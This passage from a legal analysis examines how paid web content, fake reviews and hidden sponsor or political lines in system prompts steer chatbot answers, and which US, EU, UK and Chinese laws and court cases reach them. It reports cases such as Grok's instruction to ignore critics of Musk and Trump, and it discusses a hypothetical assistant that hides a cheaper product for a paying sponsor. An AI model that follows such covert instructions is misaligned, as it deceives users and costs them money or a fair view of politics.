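LendEDU agreed to pay $350,000 and stop making such claims. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) made the settlement final after a public comment period. The complaint named the company and its three operators, but not Google or the lenders that had paid. Because LendEDU settled, no court ruled on the FTC's reasoning.

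The case is a good precedent for paid ranking sites but a weaker one for the furniture shop, whose assistant might never claim to be objective. The FTC's guides have since gone further, with an example of a website that ranks headphones and accepts money from manufacturers for higher positions. The FTC considers this deceptive even if the site doesn't claim to be independent, and says a manufacturer that pays may also be liable. A notice that the site receives money from manufacturers wouldn't be enough, because the payments determine the order.

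The shop could reply that customers expect a shop, unlike a reviewer, to push whatever earns it the most. The guides require disclosure when a significant minority of the audience doesn't understand or expect the connection. The FTC could point to the book experiment, in which more than three-quarters of the people using a persuasive sponsored assistant sensed no bias. People who sense no bias may still expect a sponsor, but the result suggests that the shop would struggle to show that nearly everyone knew about the connection. The safest notice would say that ErgoChair pays to have its chair recommended. Alice would learn much more from that than from a general remark about partners.

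### The rule on fake reviews

A company that breaks section 5 of the FTC Act for the first time usually faces an order to stop and no fine. But the FTC's rule on consumer reviews and testimonials, which took effect in October 2024, allows fines of more than $50,000 per violation for companies that knowingly break it, even if they have no earlier order against them.

The rule bans reviews and testimonials that misrepresent whether the customer exists or has used the product, including ones written by a language model. It also bans companies from presenting a review site they control as independent. An agency that invents a satisfied ErgoChair customer on Reddit would probably break the rule, since a testimonial doesn't have to appear on a review site. Many GEO pages would not break it, such as a flattering comparison that ErgoChair publishes under its own name. The rule also doesn't cover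 a sponsor's line in a system prompt, because the shop's assistant doesn't pose as a customer.

### Neutral chatbots for the federal government

The American rules that deal most directly with hidden political instructions apply only to federal purchases. President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), on July 23, 2025. It requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asked for them or they are "readily accessible to the end user".

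That exception makes the order partly a disclosure rule. A vendor can apparently sell the government a slanted model as long as users can easily find out about the slant, and vendors can comply by disclosing the system prompt, among other documents. The order also says the government should hesitate to regulate what models do in the private market. Its only named example of an ideological dogma is "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), so critics have good reason to doubt that agencies would apply the order evenly.

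The detailed guidance asks for less than the order might suggest. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, directs agencies to request four things from every vendor:

- a policy on acceptable use
- a summary document about the model, the system or its data
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report biased answers

System prompts are not on that list, but an agency may request them, along with any prompts that a reseller has added to another company's model, if it thinks the planned use calls for more documentation. A reseller's prompts could add a slant that the model maker never sees. The guidance will lapse in December 2027 unless the government extends it.

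The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) sets out a standard contract clause, from May 2026, which requires that a model's default answers not favour any party or ideology. Vendors must test for bias, where feasible with pairs of matching prompts, such as the same question about a Republican and a Democrat. If the department asks, they must also provide enough information to describe "system prompts and safety policies that materially affect model behavior". The department can withhold payment or end the contract if a vendor doesn't fix a breach.

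Vendors could still hide an instruction under this clause, because a description of a system prompt can omit a sentence and goes to the department, not to the public. Vendors must also give advance notice of important changes to the model, its training data, safety policies and content moderation, but the system prompt, which is the easiest part to change, isn't on the list. The clause doesn't yet apply to the contracts under which outside organisations run the department's national laboratories.

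Lawfare criticises the government-wide guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for setting weaker requirements for existing contracts. Agencies only have to add the new terms to these contracts "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before extending them.

### Missouri's demand and the free-speech objection

In July 2025, Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, tried to use consumer law against political bias in chatbots. Someone had asked several chatbots to rank the last five presidents "from best to worst, specifically regarding antisemitism". ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI put Trump last. Bailey called the rankings misleading, citing Trump's decision to move the American embassy in Israel to Jerusalem. He sent demands to OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

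Missouri Attorney General Bailey relied on the Missouri Merchandising Practices Act, a state law against deceiving customers, according to his *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*. He argued that chatbot companies advertised their chatbots as neutral but might have trained them to be biased. He asked the companies whether their algorithms treated political viewpoints differently and requested all internal records on how they select, curate or censor inputs.

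The legal theory resembles the one in the LendEDU case, in which a company promised objectivity and allegedly sold something else. It would merit serious consideration if a company had advertised a neutral chatbot and secretly instructed it to rank Trump last. But Bailey's announcement included no evidence of such an instruction. It relied on chatbots' answers to a question with no objectively correct answer, and chatbots can easily give a different ranking the next time someone asks.

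The larger objection is that the First Amendment gives political opinions its strongest protection and misleading advertising none, so an American regulator can punish a false claim about a product much more easily than an unfair ranking of presidents. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* cites *NRA v. Vullo*, a unanimous 2024 Supreme Court decision. A New York regulator had pressed insurers to stop serving the National Rifle Association, and the court found that officials may not use such threats to punish political speech. Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told Platformer that Bailey likewise couldn't threaten a consumer-protection investigation to change how chatbots rank Trump. Evelyn Douek of Stanford called the fraud claim "so performatively ridiculous that calling a lawyer is almost a mistake".

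Bailey's choice of companies was also odd, because he didn't write to xAI, whose chatbot, Grok, was calling itself "MechaHitler" that same week. Five months earlier, xAI had confirmed that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump. That is far better evidence of a hidden political instruction than anything in Bailey's announcement.

No lawsuit followed the threat, according to FIRE's *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech*. FIRE, a free-speech group, argues that the threat alone could push companies to change their chatbots' answers. It proposes requiring federal officials to disclose what they tell chatbot companies about moderating content. That would help with covert steering by the government, which consumer law does not cover.

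US federal election rules require a disclaimer on advertisements that a campaign for federal office pays to place on other people's websites. The rules do not specifically address a chatbot that uses such an advertisement in an answer and drops the disclaimer.

### European law on hidden payments

The European Union has a more precise rule about paid recommendations. Its Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which member states apply through their own laws, contains a list of practices that are always illegal. Four of them matter here:

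- publishing paid editorial content without making the payment clear
- showing search results without disclosing that a seller paid for a higher position
- posing as a consumer
- posting or commissioning fake consumer reviews

The rule on search results and the explicit ban on fake reviews have both applied since May 2022. Together, the four bans cover most of what a dishonest agency would do for ErgoChair on the web.

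The rule on search results could also apply to the furniture shop. The directive defines ranking as the relative prominence of products, whatever technology is used to present them, which fits a chatbot that puts ErgoChair first. The shop could argue that a conversation isn't a set of search results. Even if that argument succeeded, the directive would still prohibit hiding the commercial purpose of a practice when this is likely to change what a customer buys. The directive is probably the strongest of these laws against a hidden sponsor, but it covers only business practices towards consumers, not politics.

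### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act is newer and sounds more relevant than it is. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes the ban on AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban has applied since February 2, 2025, and the Commission's guidelines on it are not binding, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*. It binds companies that sell AI systems and those that use them, so both model makers and operators could break it. A regulator would have to show four things:

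1. The system used subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The aim or the effect was to seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision.
3. Someone made a decision that they wouldn't otherwise have made.
4. The decision caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to.

Suppose the shop's assistant hides both the sponsor and the cheaper chair, and Alice pays $540 instead of $290. A regulator could reasonably argue the first three points, but paying an extra $250 for a good chair is hardly significant harm. The case would be stronger against a chatbot that secretly promoted payday loans to people in financial trouble, as many models did in Wu and colleagues' experiment. The ban also covers harm to groups, so a regulator might try to add up small losses across thousands of customers.

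A hidden political instruction would be even harder to fit under this ban, because someone would have to explain what significant harm a voter suffers by changing her mind. But the ban is broader than covert steering in one way, because it can apply even if nobody intended to manipulate anyone, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

### The AI Act's transparency duties

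The transparency rules in Article 50 of the AI Act have applied since August 2, 2026. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and must mark generated content in a machine-readable form. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), amendments in force since July 27 gave systems already on the market until December 2 to add the marking. A company that breaks these rules can be fined €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

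The European Commission announced guidance on these duties on July 20 (*Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers*, 2026). The Commission had by then approved the text only as a draft and planned to adopt it formally once all the translations were ready, according to the accompanying communication (European Commission, 2026).

Alice still wouldn't learn from these disclosures who paid for an answer. She already knows that she is talking to a chatbot, and a marker showing that the text was generated doesn't name ErgoChair. Article 50 may help more with the pages that chatbots read. Anyone in business who publishes generated text to inform people about matters of public interest must disclose that a machine wrote it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. This rule could cover hundreds of automatically written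 policy pages, but a campaign could avoid it by having an employee review them and taking editorial responsibility.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

The EU's Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as one of these search engines and Reddit as one of these platforms (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Both have until January 2027 to comply, so the heaviest duties don't apply to them yet.

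The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can answer questions by searching the web, among other means, according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). It is less clear how the Digital Services Act (DSA) applies when ChatGPT answers without searching. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the 159.1 million people in the EU who use its search function are only part of its audience. They think the rest of the chatbot may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. If they are wrong, the DSA might not cover political slant from training or the system prompt when ChatGPT doesn't search.

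The Act requires OpenAI to assess how its service could harm elections, public debate and media diversity, reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit. The assessment must consider deliberate manipulation by outsiders, a description that fits GEO and planted propaganda well. Reddit has the same duty, so the law will soon apply to both the forum where an agency plants a comment and the chatbot that repeats it. The Act doesn't ban slanted answers or require OpenAI to publish its system prompt.

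Two other duties would help people looking for covert steering. OpenAI announced advertisements in ChatGPT for Europe only weeks before the designation, and it will have to keep a public archive of them. An auditor could use the archive to see when ErgoChair began advertising and then check whether the unlabelled answers changed. Approved researchers will be able to request internal data about risks to society, although OpenAI can object to protect trade secrets, and it may well count its system prompts among them. AlgorithmWatch, a German research group, is already using this kind of access to study whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites.

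The furniture shop gets none of this scrutiny because it has far fewer than 45 million users, and running an assistant on OpenAI's model doesn't make it a search engine.

### Paid political messages in the EU

The EU's regulation on political advertising has applied since October 10, 2025. It covers messages published for a political actor, or designed to influence an election, a referendum or a law, normally for payment or as part of a campaign. A political advertisement must carry a label that identifies it as political advertising and names its sponsor. The regulation restricts sponsorship from outside the EU in the three months before a vote.

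If a European party paid a firm to do what Visigent proposed in Massachusetts, the paid placements would need labels. Personal opinions are exempt, so a voter who praises a candidate on a forum doesn't have to disclose anything. The exemption wouldn't cover a firm that pays people to write such posts.

The regulation is harder to apply to hidden instructions. If a political party paid an operator to make its chatbot favour the party's candidates, the answers could count as political advertising, because the definition covers messages that reach people "by any means". But the regulation is designed for messages that someone can label individually. A slanted chatbot writes a different answer for each user, and an answer that merely omits a candidate's best argument may contain nothing that looks like an advertisement. If the chatbot's owner adds the instruction out of conviction and nobody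 pays, it is doubtful that the regulation applies.

### Britain and China

The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act has explicitly banned fake reviews since April 6, 2025. Companies may not post or commission them, or hide that they paid for a review, and sites that publish reviews must take reasonable steps to prevent fakes. The ban also covers selling fake reviews as a service, so it could apply directly to ErgoChair's agency. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine offenders up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court. The Act also has a general ban on misleading omissions, which might cover a sponsor's line in a system prompt even though the line isn't a review.

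China's advertising association and online platforms began work on GEO standards after the Apollo-9 broadcast, but older rules cover part of the problem. Since May 2023, China's measures on internet advertising have required search services to mark paid rankings as advertisements. Publishers must also mark product reviews and personal stories that promote something and include a way to buy it. A planted review with no shopping link could escape the rule on reviews and still influence a chatbot through its text. Invented specifications like the Apollo-9's would violate China's general ban on false advertising.

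### Where the rules stop

The table shows how far each rule reaches. "Paid page" includes comments that an agency plants on a forum.

| Rule | Applies since | Binds | Paid page | Hidden sponsor instruction | Hidden political instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US section 5, with the 2023 guides | 1938 for deceptive practices | Most businesses, including agencies | Yes, if it misleads or hides the seller | Probably | Only through false claims of neutrality |
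| US rule on fake reviews | October 2024 | Businesses | Yes, if it invents customers or disguises a review site | No | No |
| US order on federal AI purchases | July 2025, in new contracts after December 2025 | Agencies and their vendors | No | Not directly | Yes, but only in models the government buys |
| EU unfair-practices directive | May 2022 for paid search rankings | Businesses selling to consumers | Yes, if it hides the payment | Probably | No |
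| EU AI Act, manipulation | February 2025 | Model makers and operators | No | Only with significant harm | Only with significant harm |
| EU AI Act, transparency | August 2026 | Model makers and operators | Some generated text on public affairs | No | No |
| EU Digital Services Act, strictest duties | January 2027 for ChatGPT and Reddit | The largest services | As a risk to assess | As a risk to assess, but not for small shops | As a risk to assess |
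| EU political advertising regulation | October 2025 | Sponsors, agencies and publishers | Yes, if political | No | Perhaps, if someone paid |
| UK ban on fake reviews | April 2025 | Businesses and sellers of fake reviews | Yes, if it contains a fake review | No, but misleading omissions are illegal | No |
| China's internet advertising measures | May 2023 | Advertisers and publishers | Yes, if it includes a way to buy | Perhaps, as a paid ranking | No |

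The widest gap concerns an operator that slants its public chatbot for its own political reasons. In the United States, it can do so without telling anyone, unless it falsely claims the chatbot is neutral, and even then a regulator would face the free-speech objection. One argument for leaving this gap open is that newspapers have political leanings too, and a government that can order a chatbot to be neutral can also decide what neutral means. However, people can usually learn a newspaper's leanings by reading it for a while, but chatbot users see only their own answers. A duty to publish political instructions would give the government less power over opinions than a duty to be neutral. The federal purchasing order already accepts disclosure as an alternative, though only for the government's own suppliers.

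The rules also leave a gap when a chatbot summarises a signed ranking or a labelled advertisement and drops the name or label. The publisher has complied with the law, and none of these rules clearly requires the chatbot's operator to put the name or label back.

The rules against hidden sponsors are stronger as written than in practice, because a regulator first has to suspect that a payment exists. Unlike an outside auditor, the FTC can then demand the contracts and emails that would prove it. It has much less power over publishers abroad, so a foreign network of propaganda sites can ignore these disclosure rules at little risk.

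## Who answers for a steered answer

A regulator who finds proof of ErgoChair's payment still has to decide whom to pursue. ErgoChair paid, its agency wrote the text, the operator's chatbot repeated it, and the model maker trained the model that the text influenced. Each can truthfully say that the others also contributed.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands" in 1980. He was writing about governments, where a decision passes through so many offices that nobody seems to have made it. He argued that an official can still be personally responsible if she helped cause the outcome, by acting or by failing to act, and didn't do so in ignorance or under compulsion. In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to software and warned that people would also blame the computer.

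### Control, knowledge and gain

Thompson's conditions suggest control over the text and knowledge of the steering as two grounds for holding someone responsible for a steered answer. Gaining from the steering is a third ground, because covert steering serves somebody's interest.

Gain is the weakest of the three on its own. A warehouse that stores stock for ErgoChair profits from a campaign it has never heard of, and nobody would blame it. But gain is evidence of the other two, because people seldom pay for something they know nothing about. American courts also accept motive as one piece of evidence that a defendant knowingly published a falsehood.

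Someone can also know about a false answer without being able to correct it. In a lawsuit against Google, the activist Robby Starbuck alleges that its AI tools repeatedly accused him of made-up crimes. He says in his complaint, as summarised by the Delaware judge Adams (2026) in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, that a Google employee contacted him in December 2023, on the day he complained publicly. Two months later she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had just resigned. If that is accurate, it would be unfair to hold her responsible for the later answers.

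### Air Canada's chatbot

The clearest ruling in favour of a misled customer concerns an unintentional error. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. It told him he could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if he had already travelled. The answer linked to a page that said customers could not apply after travelling. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's small-claims tribunal.

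In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Rivers (2024) called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. He found that it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers don't have to check one part of a website against another. Moffatt received 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

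The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning fits the furniture shop's case well. The shop chose to put an assistant on its website, so it can't treat the assistant as a separate party. If a company can be liable for failing to check its chatbot's answers, it should also be liable for deliberately slanting them.

Alice would still have to show that the answer was untrue or misleading, that she reasonably relied on it and that it cost her money. Proving the loss is harder than it looks. If she bought ErgoChair's $540 chair because the assistant hid an equivalent one at $290, she would say she lost $250. The shop could reply that the chair sells for $540 everywhere, so she got what she paid for. Both sides could cite Rivers's decision. Rivers wrote that the customer should end up where she would have been without the misleading statement, but also that the usual measure of loss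 is the price paid minus the market value.

### Defamation suits against OpenAI, Google and Meta

Some other lawsuits over chatbot answers come from people the answers described, not from users. They are about false statements, and nobody has proved deliberate steering in any of them, but they show what courts expect a company to have known.

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely reported that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 for three independent reasons, which Tedone (2026) explains in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*. The journalist had seen OpenAI's warnings about errors and didn't believe the answer. Walters had no evidence that OpenAI had been careless or had knowingly published a falsehood. He also admitted that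 he had suffered no loss.

The court refused to treat a company as negligent just because it knows its model can make mistakes, since that would make it liable for every error, however careful it was. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Goldman considers the case too weak to settle much, and notes that OpenAI is so large that it effectively sets the industry standard by which courts would judge it. The ruling would help the furniture shop very little, because a sponsor's line in the system prompt isn't an error that happened despite the shop's efforts to prevent it, and a general warning that the assistant makes mistakes doesn't tell Alice about the payment.

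Starbuck's case against Google is still at an early stage. He wrote to the company's legal department on July 31 and August 12, 2025, and is suing over 22 statements that Google's AI tools allegedly made from August 14 onwards. As a public figure, he must eventually prove "actual malice", meaning that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly ignored the possibility. In July 2026, Adams refused to dismiss the case. Google had objected that the letters went to its lawyers, not the responsible engineers. She wasn't convinced that the lawyers could be excluded from the people responsible, because running such tools is "certainly a team effort".

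Starbuck could still lose. At this stage, a Delaware court asks only whether his account is possible. Some of his evidence is very weak, such as the chatbot's own statements that it had told 2,843,917 users falsehoods about him and that Google had deliberately biased it. To win, he will have to prove that particular people at Google had the necessary knowledge.

A warning from the victim can therefore change who is responsible. Before it arrives, a company can plausibly say it didn't know what its model was writing. If the falsehoods continue afterwards, that might show that the company itself knew about them, as the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) points out. Covert steering is harder to warn a company about, because someone has to notice the bias first.

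Other suits have had mixed results or none yet:

- Meta settled a similar claim by Starbuck in August 2025 and hired him to advise it on political bias in its chatbot, according to *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*. As of that October, no American court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot.
- Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, says customers cancelled contracts after Google falsely told them that the state had sued it (PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*). It puts its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million. In January 2026, a federal judge ruled that Google had tried too late to move the case out of state court, The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reports.
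- Sergii Grybniak sued Google and X over answers that overstated what a federal court had found against him. They were the eighth and ninth American suits of this kind, by the count in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026).

Wolf River's claim is the most useful model for a steered answer that hurts a business. If ErgoChair's agency got a chatbot to say that a rival's chairs collapse, the rival could point to cancelled orders, which Walters couldn't do.

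### A Munich court rules on control

German law can hold a company responsible without proof that it knew anything. In January 2026, people who searched Google for a Munich publishing house along with a German word for "scam" got an AI Overview describing the publisher as known for dubious business practices. The overview had confused it with other companies, and none of the linked pages made the connection.

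In May, the regional court LG München I (2026) ordered Google to stop or face fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. The court treated the overview as Google's own statement because the text had its own wording and structure and went beyond its sources. Only Google could influence the algorithms, and it could have compared the overview with the pages it drew on. The links didn't excuse Google, because readers had no particular reason to check an answer that seemed complete.

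German rules on injunctions require that the person who caused the harm had control, but not that they were at fault. The court considered whether Google's duty to check might begin only when someone complains, but didn't have to decide because the publisher had complained and Google hadn't checked.

In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) calls the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability far from ordinary. Google said it would appeal, according to ASIS International. The decision granted an order to stop but no damages, so it wouldn't get Alice her $250 back.

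The case against the operator would be weaker if a planted comment had steered the answer. The Munich court relied above all on the fact that some claims appeared in none of the sources, whereas a chatbot that repeats a fake customer's praise for ErgoChair has a source for it. The operator might still be responsible, because the wording and the overall recommendation would be the chatbot's own.

### Does American immunity cover what a model writes?

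In the United States, an operator might try to avoid such questions by relying on Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. As Villanueva (2026) explains in *Section 230 After ‘@Grok Is This True?’*, a company can't be treated as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider". But anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information counts as a provider of it, and gets no protection for that part.

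Reddit is therefore generally safe from lawsuits over a comment that ErgoChair's agency posts there. The agency isn't, because it wrote the comment.

Supporters of immunity for chatbots say the model only processes other people's material. American Action Forum's *Section 230 in the Era of Generative AI* presents a version of this argument in which the developer merely provides the machinery, because the training data came from others and the user supplied the question. Courts have long protected neutral tools, including features that recommend users' posts. The law professor Jess Miers argued for protection in Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023), disagreeing with the two politicians who wrote Section 230.

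On the opposing side, Krista Baughman, one of Starbuck's lawyers, argues in Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* that a person also learns words from others and is still responsible for the sentences she makes with them. The law professor Eugene Volokh objected in 2023 that if a model invents an accusation, no website wrote it, so immunity would leave the victim with nobody to sue. The Munich court later gave a similar reason for its decision. Miers herself has moved at least partway toward this view. Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026) quotes her saying that chatbots "don't merely 'remix' third-party content".

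On the same day in March 2026, one federal judge ruled on two cases about fraudulent investment advertisements on Facebook. Together, the rulings suggest that Section 230 is less likely to protect a company when its AI writes false text than when its algorithms only spread it. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the victims said that Meta's AI had written some of the false text, and the judge refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He reasoned that the scammers had supplied the idea, but the language was "still the creation of Meta". In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the victims complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, and the judge ruled that Section 230 barred their claim.

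The Bouck victims still lost in June. Goldman (2026) explains in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* that their argument that Meta had made false statements made the case one of securities fraud, and a federal law barred them from bringing it under state law. So the March ruling is a useful signal, but no one has won money by relying on it.

Companies have often avoided testing Section 230 immunity, since a company that can win on other grounds has little reason to risk a precedent against itself. OpenAI could have invoked the immunity against Walters but relied on ordinary defamation law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*. Google asked the court to dismiss Starbuck's case on three grounds, none of them Section 230.

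The argument against immunity seems stronger the more the model adds. EFF (2026), a digital-rights group, thinks a company has no protection when its AI fabricates harmful content, but sees a large grey area where the output mixes the user's input with the model's own. The Volokh Conspiracy suggests that an accurate summary of someone else's text may stay immune. If courts follow this approach, an operator would be liable for a false claim its model fabricated, but might not be liable for one that an agency planted and the model repeated accurately. That is unfortunate for anyone worried about covert steering, because the agency wants the model to repeat its claims accurately.

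The shop shouldn't get this protection for a sponsor's line in a system prompt, because it wrote the line itself and so partly created the resulting answer. The model maker could argue that it only supplied a neutral tool, but the Bouck ruling suggests this argument may fail if its model composed the misleading words.

### Blaming a lone employee

xAI blamed a single employee for Grok's instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump, and three months later it blamed an unauthorised change for the posts about South Africa. This defence can mean two different things: that nobody in charge knew, or that the company had taken reasonable care and someone got around its precautions. Either could be true. Neither shows that the company lacked control, since it decided who could edit the prompt and what would happen when they did.

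The defence may also backfire in an American defamation case. A public figure has to prove that the people responsible for the publication knew it was false. If one employee did write the instruction alone, he may be the responsible person whose knowledge counts. The company would then have to argue that an employee who bypassed its review had no authority to publish.

To make the defence credible, a company would need records from before the incident:

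| Record | What it would have to show |
|---|---|
| Every version of the live prompt | The exact wording, and when it took effect and ended |
| Access log | Which account made the change, and who else could have made it |
| Sign-off | That the software demanded a second person's approval, and how the employee avoided it |
| Messages and payments | That no manager asked for the change and the company received nothing for it |
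| Alerts and saved answers | When the company noticed, how quickly it acted and which users were affected |

A company can't rely only on a written rule that changes to the system prompt need approval if anyone with a password can ignore it, or on logs that the company can edit afterwards. It could automatically send a copy of each new version to an outside auditor, so that nobody could change the record unnoticed.

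xAI's public explanation in May 2025 would satisfy little of this. It gave the time of the change, 3:15 in the morning Pacific time, and said that someone had circumvented its review process. It didn't say who or how, and Platformer reported that someone had deleted many of the replies. In DiResta, in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, the propaganda researcher Renée DiResta noted that this was the second such "lone wolf" episode. She called for published prompts with a version history, disclosure when a company manually adjusts a model's behaviour, and audit trails for answers.

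The defence is much weaker when the problem recurs. After February, xAI knew that one person could slant Grok's answers without permission. When it happened again in May, the company could still say it hadn't known about the new instruction, but it could no longer say it hadn't been warned about the weakness.

Leaving the review to software doesn't solve the problem either. In the Bouck case, Meta said an automated system had checked the advertisements, so no person had seen how suspicious they looked. The judge replied that using software was Meta's choice and no excuse for not knowing. Goldman finds this reasoning superficial, because the judge didn't examine when a machine's processing should count as a company's knowledge. That question matters to OpenAI, whose automated monitoring could read a shop's line about ErgoChair without any employee seeing it.

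Where the money went is often the best test of who is responsible for a paid instruction. Suppose the furniture shop says a marketing manager added the ErgoChair instruction without telling anyone. If ErgoChair paid him privately, the shop is partly a victim. If ErgoChair paid into the shop's own account for six months, the shop's claim is hard to believe.

### Four steered answers

The grounds point to different people in four of the situations that have come up so far:

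| Situation | Control | Knowledge | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT repeats ErgoChair's list of the best chairs without naming ErgoChair | ErgoChair over the list, OpenAI over the answer | ErgoChair | Mainly ErgoChair |
| ChatGPT repeats an agency's fake customer comment from Reddit | The agency over the comment, Reddit over the thread, OpenAI over the answer | The agency, and usually ErgoChair | ErgoChair and the agency |
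| The furniture shop hides a sponsor's line in its prompt | The shop, and the model maker to a lesser degree | The shop and ErgoChair | The shop and ErgoChair |
| A platform's owner slants its chatbot's political answers | The owner's company | The owner, and whoever wrote the line | The owner, politically |

ErgoChair is responsible for whether the list on its self-promotional page is true. It signed the list but can't make ChatGPT mention its name, which OpenAI controls. OpenAI may not know about this particular answer, but its software has the page's address and could identify the source. OpenAI therefore seems to be the right one to fix the missing name, even though it gains little from leaving the name out. Alice can easily save the answer and find the page. Proving that the page caused the recommendation is much harder, and if everything on the page is true, she may have no claim.

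The planted comment is a morally simpler case, but it leaves Alice in a worse position. All three grounds apply to the agency, and to ErgoChair if it knew about the method. A company that tells its agency to get results and not explain how shouldn't escape responsibility by staying ignorant. Reddit and OpenAI have some control but no knowledge until someone complains. Alice can prove that the comment exists but usually not who wrote it, so she usually can't identify the people most responsible.

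The grounds agree most clearly on the shop with the hidden sponsor. It wrote the line, knew why and took the money. An employee who typed it on a manager's orders had little real control and perhaps no gain, so most of the responsibility belongs to the manager and the company. Here Alice could prove a good deal if she obtained the prompt. Civil courts generally ask whether something is more likely than not. If ErgoChair's share of recommendations was $p_0$ without the line and $p_1$ with it, and the line only ever added recommendations, then the chance that it caused hers is

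$$\Pr[\text{caused}]=\frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1}$$

In the earlier example, the line raised the share from 10% to 50%, so the chance that it explains any one customer's answer is 40/50, or 80%, well above more likely than not. If a web campaign raised the share from 20% to 30%, that chance would be only 33%, and Alice would probably fail even with perfect data. The influence has to more than double the rate before a customer can say it probably explains her own answer. A court might also want evidence beyond statistics.

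Only the shop can test its assistant without the line, but refusing to do so might not help it much. When Air Canada didn't say what the reduced fare would have been, Rivers assumed that the airline's evidence wouldn't have helped its case and accepted Moffatt's figure. Another court could treat missing prompts and logs the same way.

Few people would sue over $250. But if a quarter of the 400 extra customers who got the recommendation each day bought the chair, together they would overpay by $25,000 a day. Action by a regulator or a group lawsuit is more realistic than a claim by Alice alone.

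With the owner's political instruction, all three grounds again support the same conclusion, but the law gives users almost no remedy. The people who asked Grok about misinformation in February 2025 could have proved more than Alice could, because the prompt was public and xAI's co-founder confirmed what it did. But they had lost no money, and an answer that leaves out one side's evidence needn't contain a false statement about anyone. If the instruction had told Grok to accuse a named politician of a crime, the politician could have sued for defamation, using the instruction as evidence of what its writer knew.
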